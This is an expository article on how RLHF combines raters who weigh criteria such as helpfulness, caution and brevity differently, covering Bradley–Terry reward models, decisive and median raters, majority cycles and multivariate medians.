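# The decisive rater in multi-dimensional human feedback

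## How raters who weigh criteria differently enter model training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models, chiefly large language models, on people's judgements of the models' output. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to write down as rules, such as tact or usefulness. Raters (also called annotators, labelers, evaluators or voters in the research literature) read two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Training on these choices affects the model's responses to all users.

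Some raters care most that a response is helpful, others that it is cautious or short. Training usually reduces their choices to a single standard, which raises a question voting theorists have studied since the 1940s, whether one person can represent a whole group by always preferring what the majority prefers. A rater who does this is called a decisive rater, and may be a real member of the pool or a constructed one.

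### From comparisons to a trained model

Training from feedback starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate good example answers. Raters then compare its responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), illustrates one comparison with a record from PRISM, a dataset of feedback on many models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The record includes this choice but not the rater's reasons, which may have been the answer's accuracy, its caveat or its fuller explanation.

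Next the developer fits a reward model, which is often the language model itself with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. This number, r, is the response's score. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the probability to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) over all comparisons. Only differences in score matter, so adding ten points to every response's score would leave this sum unchanged.

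Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the objective as the expected score minus 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. At the optimum, each response's new probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(β·r), where r is its score. With β at 20, a gap of 0.1 between two scores multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by more than seven. Small errors in combining the raters' views can therefore cause large differences in the model's behaviour.

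The score r does not vary by rater. This is harmless if all raters perceive the same underlying quality and sometimes make mistakes. But suppose 60% of them firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to that one pair gives A a score about 0.4 higher than B's, the same as if every rater picked A 60% of the time. As Halpern and colleagues argue, fitting one score to people who really disagree aggregates their preferences, whatever the developer calls it, and the result need not match the majority's view.

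### Weight vectors and ideal points

To ask whether one rater can stand for the pool, one needs a description of what each rater wants. Researchers use two.

In the weight-vector model, a list of numbers x describes each response, for example its helpfulness, caution and brevity. Another list, θ, gives the importance of each criterion to the rater. The rater's score is the inner product ⟨θ, x⟩ = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d, and the rater prefers the response with the higher score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, built a branch of voting theory, which they named linear social choice, on this model. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, use the same score but treat the raters as draws from a wider population. In their view, a good summary of the ratings has to suit people who never rated anything and responses that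 nobody has yet compared.

The model resembles practice in that the last step of many reward models is such a weighted sum. But the features in that sum are learned by the language model, and there are thousands of them (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 in GPT-3, by Liu and colleagues' count), none labelled with a criterion such as "caution". In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) defend linearity as a simplification, citing the hypothesis that some high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's feature space. They also think the assumption is more realistic when the "voters" are a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, than when they are a crowd of people.

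*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a linear score as ordering responses by their position along one direction, which limits the rankings it can represent. If three responses lie on a straight line in feature space, no choice of weights can put the middle one first or last, so only two of the six possible orders remain. Ten responses judged on two criteria allow at most 90 orders out of more than 3.6 million. Real raters' rankings may fall outside that limit. The model also assumes that a rater trades one criterion for another at a fixed rate. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, points to a reason to doubt this assumption. A very helpful response may unavoidably carry some risk of harm, so a rater's views on helpfulness and harm may not be fully separable.

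In the ideal-point model, which goes back to the psychologist Clyde Coombs, a rater has a favourite location p in the space of responses and prefers whichever response is closer to it. A rater with a positive weight on brevity always wants a shorter answer, other things equal, down to a single word, whereas a rater with an ideal point wants answers of about a certain length and dislikes both longer and shorter ones. The Bradley–Terry formula still applies if the score is minus the squared distance to p. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) brought this model to reward learning in *PAL*. They place each user's ideal point at a weighted mix of a few shared prototype points and learn the mix from that user's choices. They warn that ordinary distance between a language model's raw features may be a poor guide to what people find similar, so their method also learns a transformation of the space.

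### How a comparison splits the pool

Both models have the same geometry underneath. Take two responses with features a and b. A weight-vector rater prefers a when ⟨θ, a⟩ > ⟨θ, b⟩, that is, when

⟨θ, a − b⟩ > 0.

The vectors θ for which this product is zero form a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two criteria and a plane if there are three. It separates the raters who prefer a from those who prefer b.

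An ideal-point rater prefers a when ‖a − p‖² < ‖b − p‖². Multiply out both squares, cancel the ‖p‖² that appears on each side, and the condition becomes

⟨p, a − b⟩ > (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²) / 2.

This is again a hyperplane at right angles to a − b, and it is the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining the two responses. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, uses this bisector to count votes in two dimensions. The only difference is that the hyperplane always passes through the origin in the weight-vector model, whereas a suitable pair of responses can put it anywhere in the ideal-point model.

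A majority vote between two responses counts how many raters' points fall on each side of a flat cut. A rater agrees with the majority when their point falls on the side with more points.

### The average, the typical and the decisive rater

A decisive rater is one who agrees with the majority on every pair of possible responses. If more than half the pool prefers one response to the other, the decisive rater does too. If the pool splits evenly, the decisive rater can have any preference between the two.

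People who speak of a "representative" rater may mean someone other than the decisive rater. Suppose each rater in a pool divides a total weight of 1 between two criteria, helpfulness and caution. 40% of raters put 0.1 on caution, 25% put 0.3 and 35% put 0.8. The average weight on caution is 0.395, but the most typical rater, meaning one from the largest group, puts 0.1 on it. Suppose this pool now compares a bolder response A with a safer response B.

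| A compared with B | Majority prefers | Average rater (0.395) | Most typical rater (0.1) | Rater at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point more helpful, 2 points less cautious | A (65%) | B | A | A |
| 1 point more helpful, 4 points less cautious | B (60%) | B | A | B |

The average rater disagrees with the majority in the first comparison, and the typical rater disagrees with it in the second. The rater at 0.3 agrees with the majority in both and will in any other comparison. With only two weights that add up to 1, each comparison divides the line of raters at a single point. Only 40% of the pool lies below 0.3 and 35% above it, so any majority must include the raters at 0.3. With three or more criteria, the raters no longer lie on a line, and a decisive rater exists only under special conditions.

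One argument for following the average rater is that this rater picks the response with the higher total score. Scores are linear, so the average rater's score for a response equals the average of everyone's scores. In the first comparison, the cautious 35% lose far more from A than the others gain, and a developer might well want that to count. But the argument only works if raters' scores share a common scale. Multiplying one rater's weights by ten changes the pool's average but, errors aside, none of that rater's choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, larger weights do make the rater's choices more consistent, but consistency is a doubtful measure of how much someone cares. Dai and Fleisig adapt a majority criterion from voting theory to RLHF. They define it through the expected difference in scores across raters and say that this expectation captures majority preference. In the first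 row of the table, however, the expected difference favours B, while 65% of the pool prefers A.

The median voter is the best known of several concepts in voting theory that resemble the decisive rater. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when options lie on a line and each voter's preferences have a single peak, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative. His result does not establish whether the median voter sides with the majority between two options that are nobody's favourite. If each voter also prefers whichever option is closer to their favourite, the median voter always sides with the majority and can, in Miller's phrase, "stand in" for all voters.

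The representative voter is closer still to the decisive rater. Rothstein (1991), in *Representative Voter Theorems*, defines this voter as someone whose strict preference for x over y implies that x defeats y by majority rule, or at least does not lose to it when the number of voters is even. Leaving ties aside, this is the decisive rater, except that Rothstein's representative is an actual individual and a decisive rater may be constructed. For several dimensions, the relevant idea is the total median, a point such that every line (or plane or hyperplane) through it has at least half the voters on each side, counting those on the line. Grofman and Feld state the classic result that, in two dimensions, an option that beats all others exists only if some voter's ideal point is a total median. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, studied the mean voter instead.

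Voting theory uses "decisive" in more than one sense. In *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012), a study of weighted voting among countries' delegates, the decisive delegate is the one whose ideal point no alternative can beat in a pairwise vote. Elsewhere, a person is decisive over two options if society must follow that person's choice between them. A decisive rater does not have that power. The rater's preferences match the majority's, but would stop matching if enough other people changed their minds.

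The definition also covers every response that a model might produce, which makes it more demanding than the nearest requirement in the RLHF literature, which Ge and colleagues call pairwise majority consistency. Their requirement applies to a fixed list of responses. If some ranking of the list agrees with the majority on every pair, and a linear reward can produce that ranking, then the reward model should produce it. They include the condition about linear rewards because they found a pool of raters whose majority ranks a list consistently in an order that no weight vector can reproduce.

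### What the raters are for

Whether a developer should aim to match the majority depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles, and often nobody states which one applies.

Raters may be hired to judge as the designers would if they had the time. OpenAI wrote in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, that "we are aligning to our preferences". The team chose raters partly by how often they agreed with its own judgements, with a soft cutoff of 75%. When the target is the designers' own weighting of the criteria, a majority vote can correct individual slips, but if most raters value caution more than the designers do, the majority is mistaken and the designers may overrule it.

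Raters may also supply evidence. When the question is whether a stated medication dose is correct, a majority of qualified judges deserves weight. Condorcet argued in the eighteenth century that if each judge is independent and right more often than not, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. When the question is about a community's standards, such as whether people find a joke offensive, the developer needs to know the share who do. A decisive rater gives the same answer whether 51% or 95% take offence, and Coyne holds that a yes-or-no summary is the wrong measure for such questions.

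In the third role, the raters have authority, something like a small legislature. Their decision gives the developer a reason to act even where the developer thinks they chose badly. The case for matching the majority is strongest here, but Coyne requires that the pool be a random or representative sample of the public and that the developer have in some sense agreed to be bound by it. Majority rule is also easier to accept for people who lose some votes and win others. In the pool above, the cautious 35% lose every comparison on which they differ from the rater at 0.3, and a developer who treats the raters as an authority would have to decide whether that is fair to them.

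Coyne recommends a separate process for each quality, with raters in the role that suits it. Coyne acknowledges that this leaves open how much each quality should count against the others, which is exactly what raters with different weight vectors disagree about. One suggestion is to ask which role raters should have in setting those weights. On Coyne's criteria, raters can be extensions or authorities but not witnesses where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard can settle the question. Much of the trade-off between helpfulness and caution seems to fit that description. If so, a decisive rater matters most to a developer who has asked a representative pool to make the trade-off, and little to one who has hired people to apply the company's guidelines.

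## When one rater's preference always matches the majority

### A single trade-off

A pool of raters is easiest to summarise when they disagree about only one thing, such as length. Suppose each rater has a preferred length and likes a response less the further it is from that length in either direction. These preferences are single-peaked, so Black's median voter theorem applies: if the number of raters is odd, the median rater's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote. A longer response loses to this favourite because the median rater and everyone who wants something shorter prefer the favourite, and together they are more than half the pool. The same argument in reverse applies to shorter responses.

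When neither response is the median rater's favourite, however, the median rater can be outvoted. Suppose three raters, whose preferred lengths are 90, 100 and 200 words, must choose between a 50-word response and a 200-word one. The rater at 90 finds very short answers useless and prefers 200 words to 50. The median rater, at 100, prefers 50 to 200. The rater at 200 picks 200, so the majority chooses the longer response against the median rater's preference, even though all three raters have single-peaked preferences. Clearwater, Puppe and Slinko (2015) note in *Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences* that single-peaked preferences do not guarantee a voter who always agrees with the majority, even on a line. The median rater cannot be outvoted in this way if every rater prefers the response closer to their ideal length, because all raters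 then switch from the shorter response to the longer one at the same point, midway between the two lengths.

Raters with weight vectors on two criteria also share a dividing point, and this makes the median rater decisive. Suppose each rater gives helpfulness and caution non-negative weights, not both zero. Dividing the two weights by their sum changes none of the rater's choices, so a single number t, the share of weight on caution, describes the rater completely. Helpfulness gets 1 − t. Let response A lead response B by h points on helpfulness and c points on caution, where either lead may be negative. The rater prefers A when

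(1 − t)h + tc > 0, which is the same as h + t(c − h) > 0.

The left side is a straight-line function of t, so it changes sign at most once as t goes from 0 to 1. If the raters are ordered by t, those who prefer A therefore form an unbroken run from one end, and those who prefer B form a run from the other. In a pool of n raters, with n odd, a strict majority has at least (n + 1)/2 members, and a run of that length from either end must include the middle rater. So the rater with the median t belongs to every majority. If that rater is indifferent, at most (n − 1)/2 raters prefer each response, and neither response has a majority.

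Five raters choose between response A, which scores 4.0 on helpfulness and 3.0 on caution, and response B, which scores 3.1 on helpfulness and 4.1 on caution.

| Weight on caution | Score for A | Score for B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.90 | 3.20 | A |
| 0.3 | 3.70 | 3.40 | A |
| 0.4 (median) | 3.60 | 3.50 | A |
| 0.7 | 3.30 | 3.80 | B |
| 0.9 | 3.10 | 4.00 | B |
| 0.48 (mean of the five) | 3.52 | 3.58 | B |

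The dividing point is 0.45. Three of the five raters, including the median rater, fall below it, but the mean falls above it, on the minority's side.

The argument needs only an order of the raters in which, for every pair of responses, those who prefer the same response stand together, so it depends very little on helpfulness or caution in particular. Economists call this the single-crossing property, and Rothstein's representative voter theorem covers every pool that has it. For a fixed list of responses, the raters can also form a tree instead of a line. Clearwater and colleagues study such pools, in which any two raters who agree on a pair also agree with everyone on the path between them. In one of their examples, a central rater ranks four options a, b, c, d, and three others each swap a different neighbouring pair in that ranking. On any comparison, at most one of the three disagrees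 with everyone else. If each of these four rankings were held by a group of raters, the central ranking would match every majority unless one of the other three groups made up more than half the pool.

The signs of the weights matter more. Suppose the two criteria are formality and length. If one rater cares only that responses are formal, another cares only that they are long, and a third wants them casual and short, the majority preferences can form a cycle. The proof still works if all raters agree that more of one particular criterion is better, because they can then be ordered by their weight on the other criterion relative to that one. Helpfulness may well be such a criterion, but it is harder to name a stylistic one.

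### Why a third criterion breaks the proof

Now let there be three criteria and three raters, each of whom cares about only one of them. They compare three responses.

| Response | Helpful | Cautious | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| R1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| R2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The helpfulness and caution raters prefer R1 to R0, the caution and brevity raters prefer R2 to R1, and the helpfulness and brevity raters prefer R0 to R2. Each majority is 2 to 1, and together the three form a cycle. No weight vector can match all three majorities, because it would have to score R1 above R0, R0 above R2 and R2 above R1. A more flexible reward model would not help, because any single score puts the responses in an order, and a cycle has no order. Averaging the three raters' weights gives each criterion equal weight, but every response then scores exactly 3, so the average can't be used to choose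 between them.

It may look odd that two criteria are safe and three are not. The reason is that fixing the sum of the weights removes a dimension. With three weights adding up to 1, the third is 1 − θ₁ − θ₂, so two numbers locate each rater. Write d₁, d₂ and d₃ for A's lead over B on the three criteria. The condition for preferring A becomes

θ₁(d₁ − d₃) + θ₂(d₂ − d₃) + d₃ > 0.

The raters are now points in a triangle, with the three specialists at its corners, and each comparison cuts the triangle along a straight line. Because d₃ acts as a free constant, the line no longer has to pass through the origin, so the geometry is that of the ideal-point model with one dimension fewer than there are criteria. With two criteria, the raters lie on a line segment and have an ordinary median. Three criteria give a triangle, and four give a tetrahedron.

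No such reduction applies to raters with ideal points. If each rater has a favourite combination of length and formality, the favourites are points on a plane, and three that do not lie on one line are enough to rule out a decisive rater. The number of criteria needed to rule one out therefore depends on whether raters want more of each quality or the right amount of it.

### The total median and Plott's pairs

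A total median extends the ordinary median to more than one dimension, in that every hyperplane through it has at least half the raters on each side. Davis, DeGroot and Hinich proved in 1972 that when preferences depend on distance from an ideal point, an option is unbeaten if and only if it is a total median of the ideal points. As Miller presents their theorem for an odd number of voters in a plane, if a total median exists, the majority ranks all options in the same order as the voter at that point.

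The equivalence between a total median and a decisive rater has a short proof. Suppose p is a total median and more than half the raters prefer A to B. If a rater at p did not share that preference, p would lie in the region of raters who prefer B or are indifferent. Draw the hyperplane through p parallel to the cut. The side facing away from A's supporters would contain fewer than half the raters, which contradicts the definition of a total median. Conversely, suppose p is not a total median. Then some hyperplane through p has fewer than half the raters on one side, even counting those on the hyperplane itself, so more than half lie strictly on the other side. A pair of responses that divides the pool along this hyperplane produces a majority preference that a rater at p does not share. A total median is therefore necessary and sufficient for pools of any size, and for ties as well, provided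 that "majority" means more than half of the whole pool and that responses can vary freely on every criterion.

Stylianou (2025) proves in *A two-player voting game in Euclidean space* that a pool can have at most one total median unless all the raters lie on a single line. In the game, two candidates, Alice and Bob, choose positions in turn. Alice wins if Bob, having seen her position, cannot find one that attracts more voters, and she can win only by choosing a total median.

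Checking every hyperplane is tedious, but Charles Plott gave a condition in 1967 that is easier to picture. It holds when the raters other than the one at the centre can be divided into pairs whose members lie in exactly opposite directions from the centre, though not necessarily at the same distance. Any cut through the centre then separates the two members of each pair or passes through both, so the two sides have the same number of raters. Plott stated the condition in terms of the direction in which each voter would most like to move from the proposed point, so it also covers preferences that do not depend on distance. His result was local, meaning that it ruled out only small changes that a majority would support. *Voting Equilibria in Multidimensional Choice Spaces* (McKelvey and Wendell, 1976) extended results of this kind to changes of any size.

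For a very large pool, comparing the shares of raters in different regions makes more sense than pairing off individuals. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) replaces the pairs with cones, which are bundles of directions spreading out from p. Each cone must contain the same share of the pool as the cone pointing the opposite way. Full symmetry, where the distribution looks the same after reflection through p, is a stronger requirement because it also constrains how far the raters lie from p.

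| Condition | Sufficient for a decisive rater at p? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| p is a total median | Yes | Yes |
| Raters away from p form exactly opposite pairs | Yes | If the pool is odd and at most one rater is at p, or even and none is |
| Opposite cones from p hold equal shares | Yes | In a continuous pool, if no share of it sits exactly at p |
| The pool is fully symmetric about p | Yes | No |
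| At least half the pool has exactly the weights p | Yes | No |

The exceptions in the last column are the most realistic way for a decisive rater to exist. Plott assumed that at most one voter sits at the centre. McKelvey and colleagues drop this assumption and give an example with two voters at the centre and three spread around them. The three cannot form opposite pairs, but the centre is still unbeaten.

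If two raters who weigh helpfulness, caution and brevity equally join the three specialists, each of the two is decisive. Any line through the middle of the triangle has at least one specialist on each side, and the two balanced raters, who are on the line, bring the count for either side to at least three of five. The balanced raters are indifferent among R0, R1 and R2, so none of the earlier 2 to 1 votes is now a majority of the pool. If R1's brevity score rises from 1 to 1.1, both of them come to prefer R1, which then beats R0 by 4 to 1 and R2 by 3 to 2. R0 still leads R2 by 2 to 1, but this isn't a majority of the five because the balanced raters are indifferent between them. With the original scores, a developer who counted only the raters with a definite preference would have found a cycle, so the result depends on how indifferent raters are counted.

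### Ties and even numbers

A pool with an even number of raters and one trade-off has two middle raters instead of one. If four raters put 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 of their weight on caution, a strict majority needs three of them, and any three consecutive raters include both the rater at 0.3 and the rater at 0.6. Any rater from 0.3 to 0.6 is therefore decisive, including a constructed rater at 0.4 or 0.5. Two decisive raters can disagree, but only when the pool splits 2 to 2. Miller gives the corresponding rule for voters who prefer the closer option, which is that a strict majority prefers x to y exactly when both middle voters do.

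In two dimensions, an even-sized pool with no decisive rater can still have a total median, where an artificial rater could be placed. Stylianou shows that four distinct points in a plane always have a total median. If the points are the corners of a four-sided figure with no inward dent, the total median is where the diagonals cross, and there may be no actual rater there. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, that point is the total median. In an odd-sized pool, a total median is always the position of an actual rater, so constructing an artificial one adds nothing.

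Larger even pools can also have a decisive rater. If an odd number of raters are at the corners of a regular polygon and one more is in the middle, the middle rater is decisive and remains so if everyone moves slightly. This is partly because a strict majority of an even pool needs a margin of at least two votes, so a decisive rater has fewer majorities to match.

### How small a change destroys a decisive rater

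In two dimensions, a small change in one rater's ideal point can leave an odd-sized pool without a decisive rater. Suppose five raters have ideal points at (0, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The outer four form two opposite pairs, so the rater at the centre is decisive. Now suppose the rater at (0, 1) moves slightly to the right, to (0.1, 1), and the pool compares a response at the centre with one at q = (0.05, −0.0025).

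A rater at p is closer to q than to the centre when ⟨p, q⟩ > ‖q‖²/2, which here is about 0.00125. The inner product is 0.05 for the rater at (1, 0) and 0.0025 for both the rater who moved and the rater at (0, −1), so three of the five prefer q. The raters at the centre and at (−1, 0) prefer the centre. No other rater has become decisive, because with an odd pool the total median would have to be one of the five raters' positions, and none of them now has the other four in opposite pairs.

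An odd pool normally has no decisive rater. Stylianou calls a set of points in a plane "in general position" if no three of them lie on a line, and in three dimensions also requires that no four lie on a plane. An odd number of points in general position in a plane, three or more, never has a total median. In three or more dimensions, the same is true of even numbers. So an odd pool with three criteria, or any pool of at least three raters with four or more criteria, has a decisive rater only if the raters' weight vectors are not in general position. This has probability zero if the weights vary continuously and independently.

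Exact coincidences are somewhat more plausible among raters than among random points. People who follow the same guideline may have the same weights, and a large group at the centre can make its members decisive, as the two balanced raters were. But even if some raters' true weights were identical, a developer's estimates of them from noisy choices would not be. Whether the estimated pool has a decisive rater may therefore depend as much on estimation error as on what people want.

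The example also shows that a failure of this kind can be minor. The response that defeats the centre is only 0.05 away from it, and each of the three raters who prefer it gains little. Formally, there is no longer a decisive rater, but a developer who kept using the centre would not be making a serious mistake here. The failure is more serious with the three specialists, because every possible summary of their preferences loses some vote by a two-thirds majority.

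### How far majority cycles can reach

McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that, without a decisive rater, a single majority cycle generally covers virtually the whole space of options, not just a few similar responses near the middle. Given almost any two options in a space of several dimensions, a chain of majority votes leads from one to the other. The chain can even end at an option that everybody likes less than the one it started from. This holds under the mild assumptions that each person's preferences vary continuously and that no two people have identical preferences in any neighbourhood.

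The three specialists make this easy to see. Start from R0, which scores 3 on helpfulness, 3 on caution and 3 on brevity.

| Step | Scores (helpful, cautious, brief) | Who prefers it to the previous response |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3, 3) | |
| 1 | (4, 4, 0) | Helpfulness and caution raters |
| 2 | (5, 1, 1) | Helpfulness and brevity raters |
| 3 | (2, 2, 2) | Caution and brevity raters |

Each change wins by 2 to 1, and the last response is worse than the first on every criterion. All three raters would therefore vote to return to the first response, which completes the cycle. If the scores had no floor or ceiling, three votes like these could lead this pool from any response to any other.

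With ideal points, it takes more majority votes to get from one option to another, and Miller explains this using the yolk. A median line has no more than half the raters strictly on either side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. If an odd pool has a total median, all its median lines pass through that point and the yolk shrinks to it. Otherwise, for any option x, some other option both beats x and lies further from the yolk's centre, so repeated votes can move the chain of winners outward. An option beats every other option that is more than two yolk radii further from the centre. Once the current winner is that much further out than a chosen target, most raters are closer to the target, and it wins the final vote.

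The same geometry limits what McKelvey's theorem implies in practice. A single vote can move the chain at most two yolk radii further from the centre. After the small move in the five-rater example, the yolk's radius is about 0.025, so reaching the outer raters' distance from the centre would take about 20 votes, each on a carefully chosen alternative. To move that far out with each vote, the chain would also have to jump back and forth across the space. Miller concludes that the popular reading of the theorem, that anything can happen under majority rule, is exaggerated.

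A developer who repeatedly tests a new version of a model against the current one, and keeps whichever most raters prefer, is building a chain of this kind. If there is a decisive rater, each strict majority win is an improvement by that rater's standards, so the chain cannot return to a version it has left. Without one, the latest version could still lose to the first, even after a long record of wins. Disaster seems unlikely, because the developer is not searching for the sequence of comparisons that leads to the worst result. An easy check would be to compare the newest version directly with some much older ones.

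### How likely cycles are among model responses

McKelvey's theorem concerns a whole space of options, but a developer has a finite list of responses to each prompt, and that list may contain no cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) calculated how the likelihood of a cycle changes as the list grows. They count a reward model as capturing the majority's preferences if, in every pair, it gives the higher score to the response the majority prefers. Leaving ties aside, they proved that such a reward model exists if and only if the list contains no majority cycle. They also proved that in any longer cycle, some three of the responses form a cycle by themselves, which makes cycles easier to look for.

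Requiring that the majority's preferences have no cycles is weaker than requiring a decisive rater with a weight vector. In Ge and colleagues' example, the majority ranks a list consistently, but no weight vector reproduces the ranking. The example would still pass the test of Liu, Long and colleagues, because their reward model may assign scores in any way. This freedom strengthens their negative result, since no reward model, linear or not, can reproduce a cycle.

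For n responses and at least three raters, they show that the probability of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability approaches 1 exponentially fast as the list grows. The simplest version of the result assumes that each rater independently draws a strict ranking of the responses, with all rankings equally likely. A more general version uses the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight measuring its appeal. A rater fills first place by drawing a response with probability proportional to its weight, then fills second place from the rest in the same way, and so on down the list. The weights must stay between two fixed positive bounds, and the constants then depend on those bounds and on the number of raters.

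The risk is much smaller for short lists. Three responses have six possible rankings, and in a simulation Liu, Long and colleagues found that about 6% of all the ways to divide a pool among those rankings produce a cycle. If three raters choose their rankings at random, the chance of a cycle is nearly the same, since 12 of the 216 possible combinations are cyclic. The theorem does not give a figure for a list of ten responses, for example, because it leaves the constants unspecified.

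The result may not predict how real rater pools behave. All the raters in the model draw independently from one distribution, so their disagreements are due to chance rather than lasting differences in what they value. A real rater who favours caution in one comparison will probably favour it in the next. The model also gives every ranking some chance of appearing, whereas raters with weight vectors can produce only a small fraction of the possible rankings when there are few criteria. With two criteria and non-negative weights, a strict majority cycle has probability zero, however many responses there are.

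The likelihood of cycles also depends on whether the pool of raters or the list of responses grows. Under the Luce model, a rater ranks a response of weight 2 above one of weight 1 with probability two thirds, and the majority of a pool of thousands would almost certainly do the same. So if the list is fixed and its weights all differ, adding raters makes cycles rarer. The theorem instead covers a fixed number of raters and a growing list. Because the weights are bounded, a very long list must include many responses of almost equal weight, and a rater is about as likely to prefer one of these as another. Some of the cycles that the theorem predicts will be among these responses.

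A cycle may also not affect the choice of a best response. In one example by Liu, Long and colleagues, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. A developer who only wants the model to give the winning answer could ignore the cycle. But in the same model, the probability that some response beats all the others also falls, roughly as 1/√n with three raters and closer to 1/n with large pools. This holds even if one response has a much larger weight than the rest, as long as the weights respect the bounds.

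Other populations, at the opposite extreme, have a decisive rater by construction. The best-known example is the Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. It is symmetric about its mean in any number of dimensions, so every hyperplane through the mean divides it exactly in half, and the mean is a total median. If raters' positions follow a Gaussian distribution, the average rater, the median rater and the decisive rater are the same, and no set of responses can produce a cycle.

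A finite sample from that population almost never has a decisive rater, because its points are in general position. This conflicts only mildly with the Gaussian result. When a comparison leaves the average member of the population indifferent, the population splits evenly, and a random sample of 1,000 raters will usually split within about three percentage points of even. With only a few criteria, the most lopsided of these comparisons should not split the sample much more unevenly. The population's decisive rater can therefore disagree with the sample's majority only in fairly close votes, and a different sample might well have reversed those votes.

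How close a real pool comes to this depends on how its raters' priorities are distributed, not simply on whether they disagree. Two equally large camps with opposite priorities can be symmetric about the midpoint between them. A constructed rater at that midpoint is then decisive, even though nobody in the pool shares that rater's views and every vote that pits one camp against the other is a tie. Three camps with different priorities are worse for majority rule than two, as the specialists showed.

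Spreading the raters evenly does not help either. Suppose a pool covers all weightings of three criteria uniformly, so that it fills the triangle. A line from any corner to the middle of the opposite side divides the pool in half, so a total median could only be the point where these lines meet, the triangle's centre. But a line through the centre parallel to one side leaves four ninths of the area on one side and five ninths on the other. A majority of about 56% can therefore overrule the average rater, and no other rater is decisive either. This majority is below 64%, the limit that Caplin and Nalebuff established for votes against the mean voter's favourite under certain conditions on the distribution. A developer with such a pool needs a substitute for the decisive rater, usually some kind of median, and has to accept that the substitute will lose some votes.

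## Ways to take a median over several criteria

The median of a list of numbers is the middle one after sorting, but weight vectors have no natural order, since (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) is neither above nor below (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Statisticians have therefore extended the median by keeping one of its one-dimensional properties, and different properties lead to different points. Chen and Nason (2020) compare six of these medians in *A new method for computing the projection median*. For a pool of raters, the simplest options are the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and the medoid, which is always one rater's actual point. Each takes one point per rater as input, either a weight vector or an ideal point.

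### How to compute each median

To find the coordinate-wise median, a developer sorts all the raters' weights on helpfulness and takes the middle value, then does the same for caution and every other criterion. With an even number of raters, any value between the two middle ones qualifies, and people usually take the midpoint.

The coordinate-wise median fails for the three specialists, whose weights on helpfulness, caution and brevity are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each criterion gets zero weight from two of the three, so its median weight is 0. The result is (0, 0, 0), and a reward model with these weights would give every response the same score. This happens whenever each criterion is ignored by more than half the pool, which is only possible with three or more criteria. It may be rare in a human pool, since most people probably care at least a little about every criterion. It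 seems more likely when the "voters" are written principles that each concern a single quality.

The geometric median is the point z with the smallest total distance to the raters' points p₁, …, p_n:

minimise ‖z − p₁‖ + ‖z − p₂‖ + … + ‖z − p_n‖.

On a line, the geometric median is the ordinary median. Vardi and Zhang, in *The multivariate L1-median and associated data depth*, trace the problem of finding it back to Fermat in the seventeenth century. Their example is a company choosing a warehouse site that minimises the cost of daily trips to its customers. They note that the answer is unique unless all the points lie on one line. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, describe it as the point where the raters' pulls cancel. Each rater pulls the summary towards their own point with the same strength, however far away they are,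 whereas with the mean a rater's pull grows with distance.

No general formula gives the geometric median directly, so the usual method is to start somewhere and improve the guess. Endre Weiszfeld published the standard procedure in 1937. If d₁, …, d_n are the distances from the current guess to the raters, the next guess is

(p₁/d₁ + … + p_n/d_n) / (1/d₁ + … + 1/d_n),

which is an average that gives nearby raters more weight. Take three raters whose weights on helpfulness and caution are (1, 2), (3, 3) and (9, 1). Their distances from their average, (4.33, 2), are 3.33, 1.67 and 4.77, so the rater at (3, 3) counts nearly three times as much as the one at (9, 1). The next guess is (3.59, 2.35), and further rounds approach (3, 3), which is the geometric median.

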